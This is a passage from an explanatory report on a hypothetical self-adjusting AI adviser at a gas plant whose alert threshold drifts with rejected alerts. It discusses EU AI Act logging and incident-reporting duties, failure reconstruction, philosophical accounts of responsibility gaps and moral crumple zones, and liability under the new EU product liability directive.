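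People can reduce these risks by regularly testing and approving a newer reference version. A recent version contains more of what the adviser has learned, but engineers have had less time to discover its faults. Keeping the previous reference version as well gives the manager a fallback if the latest one proves unsafe.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

If the adviser counts as a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider and the deployer. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the changes made in July 2026.

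| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records relevant events throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if it may be dangerous |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
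| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help identify risks and possible substantial modifications, and support monitoring. A self-adjusting adviser's logs could hardly meet these requirements without parameter values, because nobody could tell from them whether a parameter had left the range in the first assessment. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe any changes the provider planned in advance and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret the logs.

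The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The gas plant would have about three precursors in that time. It would be more useful to keep records at least from one major overhaul to the next, since an overhaul may reveal damage that began long before. Data protection law also applies to logs that identify supervisors, so the plant may have to separate names from technical data.

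Article 26(5) can apply before anyone is hurt. For example, a crew might find a cracked impeller on a machine that had triggered no alert, and the manager might conclude that the adviser may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use, which is safe only if the plant's fallback works.

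The provider's monitoring under Article 72 must show whether the system continues to meet the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must cover interactions with other AI systems, such as those between the ward monitor and the pre-operative system in CERRE's hypothetical hospital. The provider must describe its methods in a monitoring plan. A binding template for this plan was due in February 2026, but the July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027.

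An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction or involvement leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the deployer.

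The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the harm, and the time runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the gas supply;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for most other serious incidents.

The first report may be incomplete, which helps when the system is self-adjusting, because finding the version and the feedback that led to it may take longer than two days.

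Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incidents involving high-risk systems and leaves general-purpose models to separate rules. The Commission's consultation on the draft and a reporting template ended on 7 November 2025. The final guidance had still not appeared in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Providers can therefore use the draft to prepare, but they should expect changes.

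The starting date for incident reporting is less clear than the date for logging. Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The amended text does not expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, which suggests that they have applied since 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, dates the duty to report serious incidents from 2 December 2027 for these systems. The later date seems more workable, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk also apply only from then. A provider with an adviser already in service should still ask its national authority which date applies.

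After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Automatic learning can destroy the same evidence, although it is not an investigation. At the gas plant, the next rejected alert could change the threshold, and a hurried rollback could erase the version that was running. The supervisor should therefore be able to pause learning as soon as the compressor is safe, and the adviser should save a complete copy of itself at that moment.

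## Reconstructing a failure and assigning responsibility

Suppose one of the invented gas plant's compressors fails dangerously on a night when the adviser put *p* at 0.03. The plant's managers had accepted the provider's 5 per cent rule without a cap, and supervisors had since rejected 14 alerts, which raised the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0396. The supervisor on duty therefore received no alert and kept the compressor running.

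People will want to know at once whose fault it was. Investigators can answer fairly only after they have worked out what happened, in this order:

1. Stop the adviser from learning and preserve its state.
2. Establish what it advised and what the screen showed.
3. Replay the case on the reference version.
4. Trace each parameter change to its trigger and to the person who approved it.
5. Ask what the operator could have known and done.

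### Preserving the evidence

The saved copy of the adviser may differ from the version that gave the advice, for example if a supervisor rejected an alert on another compressor between the failure and the pause. If so, investigators have to rebuild the earlier version from the record of changes. They should also secure the broken parts, the sensor filter settings, the shift handover notes and the provider's copies of the parameters.

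The process safety manager should not lead the investigation, and the provider should not run the replay alone, because investigators have to examine the decisions of both.

Investigators next compare the adviser's calculation with what the supervisor saw. For example, the screen may have shown only "normal", with the estimate and threshold on a second page that supervisors rarely opened. Investigators should interview the supervisor before showing them the log, because people who have read that *p* was 0.03 may come to believe they knew it at the time.

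### Replaying the night

Engineers run the stored readings through three versions of the adviser.

| Version | Alert threshold | Alert at *p* = 0.03? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 0.02 | Yes |
| Version with a 25 per cent cap | 0.0243 | Yes |
| Version in use that night | 0.0396 | No |

Only the threshold had changed, so all three versions give the same estimate. If the estimates had also changed, engineers would have to undo one change at a time to find out which change removed the alert.

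Stopping was the cheaper choice that night by the plant's own costs, so the supervisor should have received an alert. This would have been true even if the compressor had survived, as it would on about 97 of 100 such nights. Investigators should therefore also replay the nights when nothing happened. If the raised threshold removed alerts on 20 of them, the plant had the same problem 20 times before the accident.

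A replay shows what the adviser would have recommended, but not how the supervisor would have responded. Suppose supervisors had shut down after 60 per cent of similar alerts in the past, and a shutdown prevents this kind of failure nine times in ten. The alert would then have had a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent chance of preventing the failure. If supervisors had shut down after only half of those alerts, the chance would have been 45 per cent.

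Even the past rate may be misleading. If the threshold had stayed at 0.02, supervisors would have received more alerts in the preceding weeks, most of them needless, and might have become more likely to reject the next one. The simulation of the X-15 accident had a similar limitation because it left out the pilot.

The plant can get a better estimate by testing supervisors at another site who have not heard about the failure. They work through that night's readings in a simulator, mixed in with ordinary cases, and half of them, chosen at random, receive the alert. If 14 of the 20 supervisors with the alert stop the compressor, compared with 4 of the 20 without it, the alert raises the share who stop from 20 to 70 per cent. The groups are small and the setting is simulated, but the comparison at least measures the effect of the alert itself.

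### Tracing the changes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from source data through recommendation, decision and effect to feedback. At the gas plant, the feedback matters most, because each supervisor's decision altered the next recommendation.

The log contains 14 threshold changes, each triggered by a rejected alert and none with a recorded approver. The only approval investigators can find is the managers' acceptance of the rule when they installed the adviser.

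The threshold passed 0.03 at the ninth rejection, but blaming the supervisor who made it would be unfair, because that rejection differed from the other 13 only in its order. A fairer test of responsibility is to change one part of the history and see whether the alert returns. Suppose six supervisors made the 14 rejections, and none made more than four.

| What might have been different | Threshold that night | Alert at *p* = 0.03? |
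|---|---|---|
| One rejection fewer | 0.0377 | No |
| Four rejections fewer, all by one supervisor | 0.0326 | No |
| Managers set a 25 per cent cap | 0.0243 | Yes |
| The process safety manager restored the reference version and paused learning | 0.02 | Yes |
| The provider left out the 5 per cent rule | 0.02 | Yes |

No single supervisor could have kept the alert by accepting more recommendations, but the managers, the process safety manager and the provider could each have kept it alone. This test is too lenient to settle blame by itself, because each of the six supervisors could offer the same excuse even if they had all agreed to silence the alerts. Investigators also have to ask what people knew.

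### What each person answers for

The supervisor on duty could have stopped the compressor without a recommendation but had no apparent reason to do so. Sterz and colleagues treat knowledge as a condition for moral responsibility, and this supervisor lacked the necessary knowledge. Investigators can check this by asking whether other competent supervisors would have acted differently with the same screen and training. The answer could change if the compressor had been making a strange noise or a crew had reported a worn bearing.

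The supervisors who rejected the 14 alerts are each responsible for their decision about one machine on one night. A supervisor who rejected an alert after an inspection has little to explain. One who did so to meet a production target took a risk with that compressor, and the later rejections were riskier. The fourteenth alert appeared only because *p* was above 0.0377, where keeping the machine running costs almost twice as much on average as stopping it. But unless somebody had told the supervisors that rejections raised the threshold, they are not responsible for the alert that later failed to appear.

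The process safety manager, as parameter owner, had the authority to reverse the changes. If the manager received 14 notices and ignored them, that is a serious failure. If the adviser sent no notices and the plant allowed no time for reviews, the manager had little chance to act. Even then, the manager could have asked what the adviser was able to change when they took the job.

The managers who set no cap accepted a rule that could move the threshold without limit. They could have used simple arithmetic to work out how far 14 rejections would move it. They also set the production targets, so they share responsibility for any rejections those targets encouraged.

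The provider designed feedback that treats a supervisor's opinion as evidence about a machine. Its engineers could have found the problem by testing the rule before release. If they warned the plant and recommended a cap, the managers who declined the cap bear more of the responsibility.

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro argues that accountability should follow the chain of design decisions as well as the chain of operational command. Investigators should ask why the designers did not anticipate the failure. Santoro's examples are hypothetical and come from policing and counter-terrorism, but the argument fits the gas plant well because the people whose decisions could have kept the alert were not in the control room.

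One party's responsibility does not reduce another's. The provider is still responsible for the flaws in its design even though the managers failed to set a cap, but a court that awards compensation may have to divide the amount among those responsible.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that people must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have real alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does unless it fails to work as specified, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

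A machine that learns in use undermines this arrangement, because its manufacturer cannot specify everything it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so nobody could have predicted what it did. Proof that the lift will eventually reach its best performance does not rule out such failures, because it learns by trial and error and will make mistakes on the way.

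Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to justly take responsibility for them. Society could avoid this responsibility gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

The gas plant's provider would have trouble using the lift manufacturer's excuse because, although it could not know how many alerts supervisors would reject, it could calculate exactly how any number of rejections would change the threshold. Matthias distinguishes systems with explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct, from neural networks, whose stored information they cannot read directly. The threshold is closer to the first kind, since it is a single number that changes by a published formula.

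Matthias mentions in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as a separate point. At the gas plant, this point is nearly central. The provider is responsible for what it told the plant about the rule, even though it may not be responsible for a particular alert.

The argument is stronger if the threshold stays at 0.02 and the adviser refits a neural network every night. Suppose one refit lowers the estimate for this compressor from 0.03 to 0.015, and no engineer can work out why. Nobody could have predicted that particular error, but someone decided to put each refit into service without testing it. Bearings wear over months, so the plant could have waited for a test. The kind of gap Matthias describes would remain only where the work could not be done safely with tested releases.

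### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers several things, and that AI can create a separate gap in each. The last column applies their distinctions to the gas plant.

| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | Possible gap at the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Each supervisor has a fair excuse, and the managers may claim one |
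| Moral accountability | Being able to explain one's reasons to others | The supervisor cannot explain to an injured colleague why there was no alert |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it | An inspector who accepted the plant's safety case cannot explain how the adviser changed |
| Active responsibility | A forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | The provider's engineers see only fewer nuisance alarms, and nobody considers a cap to be their job |

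Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. A complete log would have let the supervisor and the inspector explain what happened, but it would not have led anybody to set a cap. At this plant, the gap in active responsibility came first and caused the most damage.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the problem predates learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies have long been able to cause harm through the small contributions of so many people that no individual seems to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The 14 rejections fit this description, and the same drift could have happened on paper if a clerk had raised the threshold after each one. Learning software makes such cases more common and harder to inspect.

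They are equally sceptical that better explanations would solve the problem. Engineers may be able to explain a system after an accident even though nobody could have predicted its behaviour in time. People can also deserve blame without anyone being able to explain how the system works. In one of their examples, a car company's manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. A plant manager who knowingly allowed untested nightly refits would be in much the same position.

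### Failures for which nobody is to blame

Others accept that nobody may be culpable for some accidents but deny that this is a new problem, or even a moral one. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller took this view in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller hold that society must reduce the total risk from a technology and also minimise the risk to each person, with a tolerance for failure as low as technology allows. If it has done both, they consider any remaining accident acceptable even when nobody is culpable.

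Such an accident could happen at the gas plant. Suppose a compressor fails when *p* is 0.015 and the threshold is still 0.02. No version of the adviser would have raised an alert, and none should have, because the expected loss was about 0.74 for continuing to run and 0.99 for stopping. About 15 in every 1,000 such decisions will end in a failure, so investigators may find nobody to blame if the estimates were sound and the plant had chosen its costs carefully.

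The failure at *p* = 0.03 is different because a cap would have preserved the alert and was easy to add. The plant had not taken all reasonable precautions, so people can still be culpable on Simpson and Müller's view.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the argument assumes what is in dispute. Bridge engineering has established standards of care, but people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. They also warn against leaving the standard to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did enough. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on professional opinion for this reason.

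The objection has some force at the gas plant, where a provider could claim that uncapped rules were normal in its industry. An investigator should not accept that as a complete answer. But the objection does not refute the central claim that some failures are nobody's fault, and investigators who must always blame someone will sometimes blame the wrong party.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves propose designing systems for meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and they use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. This version applies to people, software and organisation together and has two conditions.

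Tracking requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. At the gas plant, the threshold should respond to the plant's judgement of the two costs. Under the 5 per cent rule, it responded to rejections, some of which had more to do with production targets than with those costs. The plant therefore failed the tracking condition, even though human decisions moved the threshold at every step.

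Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person in the chain of design, development and use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and be able to live up to that role. The provider's engineers understood the rule but did not know the plant's costs, and the managers, who knew the costs, had never worked out how the rule would affect them. If nobody had briefed the process safety manager on either, the plant failed this condition too.

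The two conditions identify what was wrong before anyone was hurt, so they are more useful to a plant buying an adviser than a theory that applies only after an accident. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that learning systems that can reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control unless they demonstrably track people's reasons. An adviser with a cap, inspection-based feedback and a well-informed parameter owner is much more likely to meet both conditions.

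They describe their proposal as a sketch that needs further work. It does not specify how much knowledge is enough or how to weigh the provider's failure against the managers'. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a parameter owner and giving that person a day's training.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, the public often settles on a culprit long before investigators finish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

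One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that remained full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core. In a headline, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the sequence and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

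In the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The French investigators described a combination of causes, including training and the feedback the pilots received, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft of the same model.

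Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A few days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that prosecutors might charge the safety driver. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for about four seconds, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but criminal liability fell on the driver alone.

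The operators in these cases did make mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, but an account that ends with those mistakes leaves out the people who designed the controls, postponed the maintenance or created the job.

### Limits of the evidence

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer. The public heard about the harm only after months of inquiries, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

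Elish's argument rests on a few famous cases, so it cannot show how often blame falls unfairly on operators. It also concerns public perceptions, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court reached a very different conclusion about flight 447. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, calling them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The trade magazine Airways reported that the court believed the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros. The litigation is set to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009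 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

The verdict shows that blame can move from operators to organisations, though in this case it took 17 years. It is consistent with Elish's account of the first headlines, which damaged the pilots' reputations long before the trial.

At the gas plant, the supervisor on duty is an obvious person to blame, since "supervisor kept compressor running at 3 per cent risk" is true but misleading. The supervisors who rejected alerts may be even more exposed, because the log contains 14 entries with their names and reasons but no entry for the day the managers failed to set a cap. Recording operators' decisions in detail and managers' decisions hardly at all makes unfair blame more likely. The plant should also record who approved the adviser's limits, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

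### Explanation against attribution

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of assigning responsibility depends partly on how people and software share the work. They borrow the idea of an oracle from computability theory, where a machine may pause its calculation to ask an outside source a question. In their analysis, the person is the oracle, and there are three main arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the process or let it continue.
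- In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and then asks one real question, and the person's answer becomes the result.
- In an involved interaction, the machine asks several questions and uses the answers in further calculations.

A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about times, stops and kinds of road.

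More questions make the process easier to explain, because each one shows what the machine is working on and breaks one large black box into smaller ones. But they make it harder to tell which human or machine decision had the most effect on the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and attribution unavoidable.

On any single night, the gas plant's supervisor accepted or rejected one recommendation, which was close to trivial monitoring. Over several weeks, however, every rejection altered the calculations that followed. This created an involved interaction that nobody had designed and that the supervisors did not know about.

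The case supports half of the argument. Attribution was difficult because no single rejection removed the alert. But the supervisors' answers did not make the process easier to understand at the time, because nobody told them how the adviser was using them, and the explanation came later from the log.

The trade-off may also be avoidable here. Chiodo and colleagues define the three arrangements mathematically, but they argue for the trade-off in prose and do not prove it. If the process safety manager had to approve every threshold change, investigators would have the same detailed record and a named person for each step. This would take up the manager's time, but it is more practical for a plant to review a few threshold changes than for a company to review thousands of exchanges between a person and a chatbot.

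### Safety investigation and blame

Safety investigators try to establish what would have prevented a failure and what would prevent the next one, while disciplinary or criminal investigators try to establish whether someone broke a duty and whether that caused the harm. International aviation rules separate the two kinds of inquiry and give prevention as the sole purpose of an accident investigation.

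Assigning blame requires stronger proof of cause than recommending a safety fix. In 2023, a lower French court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found "imprudence" but no certain causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A safety investigator who suspects a sensor can recommend replacing it without that certainty. At the gas plant, a 54 per cent chance that an alert would have prevented the failure is ample reason to cap the threshold, but weak grounds for punishing anyone.

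Safety investigators also look for causes that involve no wrongdoing. Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human oversight into five categories, which can keep an inquiry from stopping at the operator. Applied to the gas plant, they give:

- the machine, which raised its own threshold;
- the workflow, in which nobody approved the changes;
- the interface, which hid the estimate and the threshold on a second page;
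- the people, some of whom rejected alerts without an inspection;
- outside pressures, such as production targets.

Investigators need this wider reconstruction to assign blame. Without it, managers may dismiss a supervisor but leave the rule running, and the next supervisor will not receive an alert either.

Safety investigators need people to be candid. A supervisor who expects to be dismissed has good reason to say that every rejection followed an inspection, and the investigators would then miss the effect of production targets. But an investigation that cannot lead to blame also has problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people have less incentive to work safely if they can regularly avoid blame, and that victims have a legitimate interest in knowing whether someone wronged them. A provider may also refuse to hand over its design records until someone with legal powers demands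 them.

The plant can give both inquiries the log, the replay results and the broken parts, while keeping the safety interviews separate. It can promise not to discipline anyone for what they disclose in those interviews, except in cases of deliberate harm or serious recklessness. It cannot make that promise for the police or the courts, and should tell supervisors so before they speak.

Safety measures should not wait for a decision about blame. Once the replay shows that the 5 per cent rule removed the alert, the provider should warn any other plants that use its adviser, because their thresholds may be rising too, and cap or switch off the rule.

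## Who is legally liable

If a failing compressor at the hypothetical gas plant injures a worker, the worker needs to know whom to sue and what to prove. Under fault-based liability, which includes negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant took less care than the law requires and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Strict product liability still requires a defect, so a provider is not liable for every accident in which its software played a part.

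The European Union's main rules on strict product liability are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The directive covers only products sold or first used from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a claim under it. How it would treat a self-adjusting adviser is therefore a matter of interpretation.

### Products, harms and claimants

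Article 4 counts software as a product. According to one of the directive's recitals (introductory passages that guide courts but do not bind them), this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. The gas plant's provider therefore counts as a manufacturer even if it only sells the plant access to a server.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one.

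The directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, including the income they lose as a result. It doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or the defective product itself. The gas plant therefore can't use the directive to recover the cost of a compressor or lost production, but an injured worker can claim, and so can an insurer that has paid the worker and taken over the claim. The directive also excludes non-commercial open-source software and nuclear accidents covered by international conventions.

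### When a learning product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists several that matter for an adviser. They include the effect of any ability to keep learning, the foreseeable effect of connected products, and, for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so. A recital gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product. Under another recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

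An adviser that misses a failure is not automatically defective. If *p* was 0.015 and the threshold was still 0.02, the adviser worked as designed, and an alert would have been wrong given the plant's costs. An injured worker could reply that the public expects a warning system to warn of failures. A court would have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a system that relies on probabilities.

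The provider cannot avoid liability just by stating in the manual that "the threshold may rise", because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider also has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including users' lapses of concentration.

A better version of a product does not by itself prove that another version is defective. The provider might use this rule to dismiss a replay in which the reference version raised an alert and the current one did not. But the worker could also argue that the learning rule raised the threshold without any evidence about the machine.

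### Changes while the manufacturer keeps control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it never supplies them.

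A provider that can update the adviser remotely therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the threshold was 0.02 on delivery. A provider without remote access would have a better chance of doing so, although the software already contained the 5 per cent rule on delivery.

A second defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. It would not help with the 5 per cent rule, because anyone could have calculated the effect of 14 rejections. It might help more with an unexplained error from a nightly refit, although the worker could argue that the danger of releasing untested refits was well known.

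### Evidence and presumptions

The worker has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Most of the evidence is on the provider's computers, so Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. A court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, in which case handing over thousands of unlabelled parameter values would not be enough.

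Article 10 also contains presumptions, which the defendant may rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example at the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The provider does not produce its parameter records |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The adviser lacks the logs that the AI Act requires |
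| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | A defect | Difficult to apply, since a missing alert looks like normal operation |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | A wrongly suppressed alert precedes a compressor injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely and too difficult to prove | Nobody can explain a refit that lowered the estimate |

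The second presumption will be of limited use for stand-alone high-risk systems until the AI Act's requirements for them apply in December 2027. The disclosure duty covers only the parties to the case, so if the worker sues the provider alone, national procedural rules determine whether the plant has to produce its records of what the screen showed.

### Who becomes the manufacturer after a change

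Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in product safety law where one exists, so the AI Act's definition would probably matter for a high-risk adviser. The new manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not change.

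If a manufacturer keeps control of a connected adviser as long as it can supply updates, almost no change to the adviser would be outside its control, and Article 8(2) would rarely apply. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the provider had authorised the particular change. Both readings are consistent with the text.

### Whether learning can bring an older system under the new rules

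If the plant had installed its adviser in October 2026, the old law would normally continue to apply, and under that law it was disputed whether software counted as a product. But the European Union's lawmakers added a recital saying that when continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified product counts as newly supplied or put into service at the time of the modification. By the same reasoning, the ten-year period after which claims normally expire would restart.

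If the provider had assessed thresholds only up to 0.025, the fifth rejection would take the adviser beyond that range, to 0.0255. If this happened in January 2027, a worker injured that February could argue that the new directive applies, but the same step in November 2026 would not support that argument. Which law applies could therefore depend on the record of parameter changes.

The argument has two weaknesses. A recital cannot override the articles, which keep older products under the old law, and the argument applies only if the change is substantial. A provider that documented the full drift in advance could deny that the change was substantial, because the AI Act does not treat such planned changes that way. Oddly, a provider might then stay under the old rules if it foresaw a dangerous drift, but would face the new ones if it overlooked the drift. A court might avoid this result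 by giving less weight to the provider's documentation, but none has ruled on the question.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

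Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but its proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

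A worker is in a weaker position in a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, because a directive generally creates no duties between private parties on its own. The worker would have to sue a private provider under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions can also differ on points that matter for learning systems. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose softer wording than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in the table, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

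### What remains for the deployer

The directive applies mainly to manufacturers and does not replace other claims under national law. A plant that has not become a manufacturer can still be liable for negligence if it owed the worker a duty of care and its breach of that duty caused the injury.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed breach as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

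*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. The gas plant's alert threshold follows from almost the same comparison, but a court need not accept the plant's figures. If it decided that a missed failure was as bad as 99 needless shutdowns instead of 49, because the plant had undervalued injuries to workers, the right threshold would be 0.01. At *p* = 0.015, running the compressor would then have an expected loss of about 1.49, against 0.99 for stopping it. A plant that followed its own threshold could still have been careless in choosing it.

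The plant also has duties as an employer. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, employers must ensure the safety of workers in every aspect related to the work. Employers keep this responsibility even if they hire outside specialists, and even though workers have safety duties of their own. As a site operator, the plant has further duties towards neighbours, and some countries make the owners of certain gas installations liable to neighbours even when the owners are not at fault.

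An injured employee often can't sue the employer. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays the worker regardless of fault, and the employer is generally liable to the worker only if it caused the accident intentionally. The insurer can recover its costs from a grossly negligent employer, and removing a safety limit without telling anyone might count as gross negligence.

The AI Act gives injured people no general right to damages, but a breach of it could help them prove fault. For example, a court could treat an untrained overseer or a failure to monitor the system as evidence that the deployer was careless. National courts have not yet settled whether a breach is enough for a claim by itself. Compliance would not be a complete defence, since a deployer can meet the Act's formal duties and still ignore a danger it knows about.

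### Contracts that shift the cost

Under Article 15, a provider cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract. A clause in the plant's purchase agreement that caps damages at the price of the software would not affect the worker's claim. But the contract can determine who finally bears the cost.

Suppose the worker's damages are 1 million euros, and the contract makes the plant responsible for 30 per cent of losses caused by its failure to review parameter changes. The worker can recover the full million from the provider, which can then claim 300,000 euros from the plant. If the plant is insolvent, the provider bears the whole cost unless it has insurance.

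The contract should at least specify who may remove a cap, who must act on the adviser's warnings, and how each side gets the other's records. An indemnity is worth less without those records, because neither side can show which of them caused the loss. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can also agree not to seek repayment from that company, but the injured person's rights stay the same.

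### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before a claimant sued. If a defendant refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved fault, and that fault had probably influenced the system's output or failure to produce one, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output or failure.

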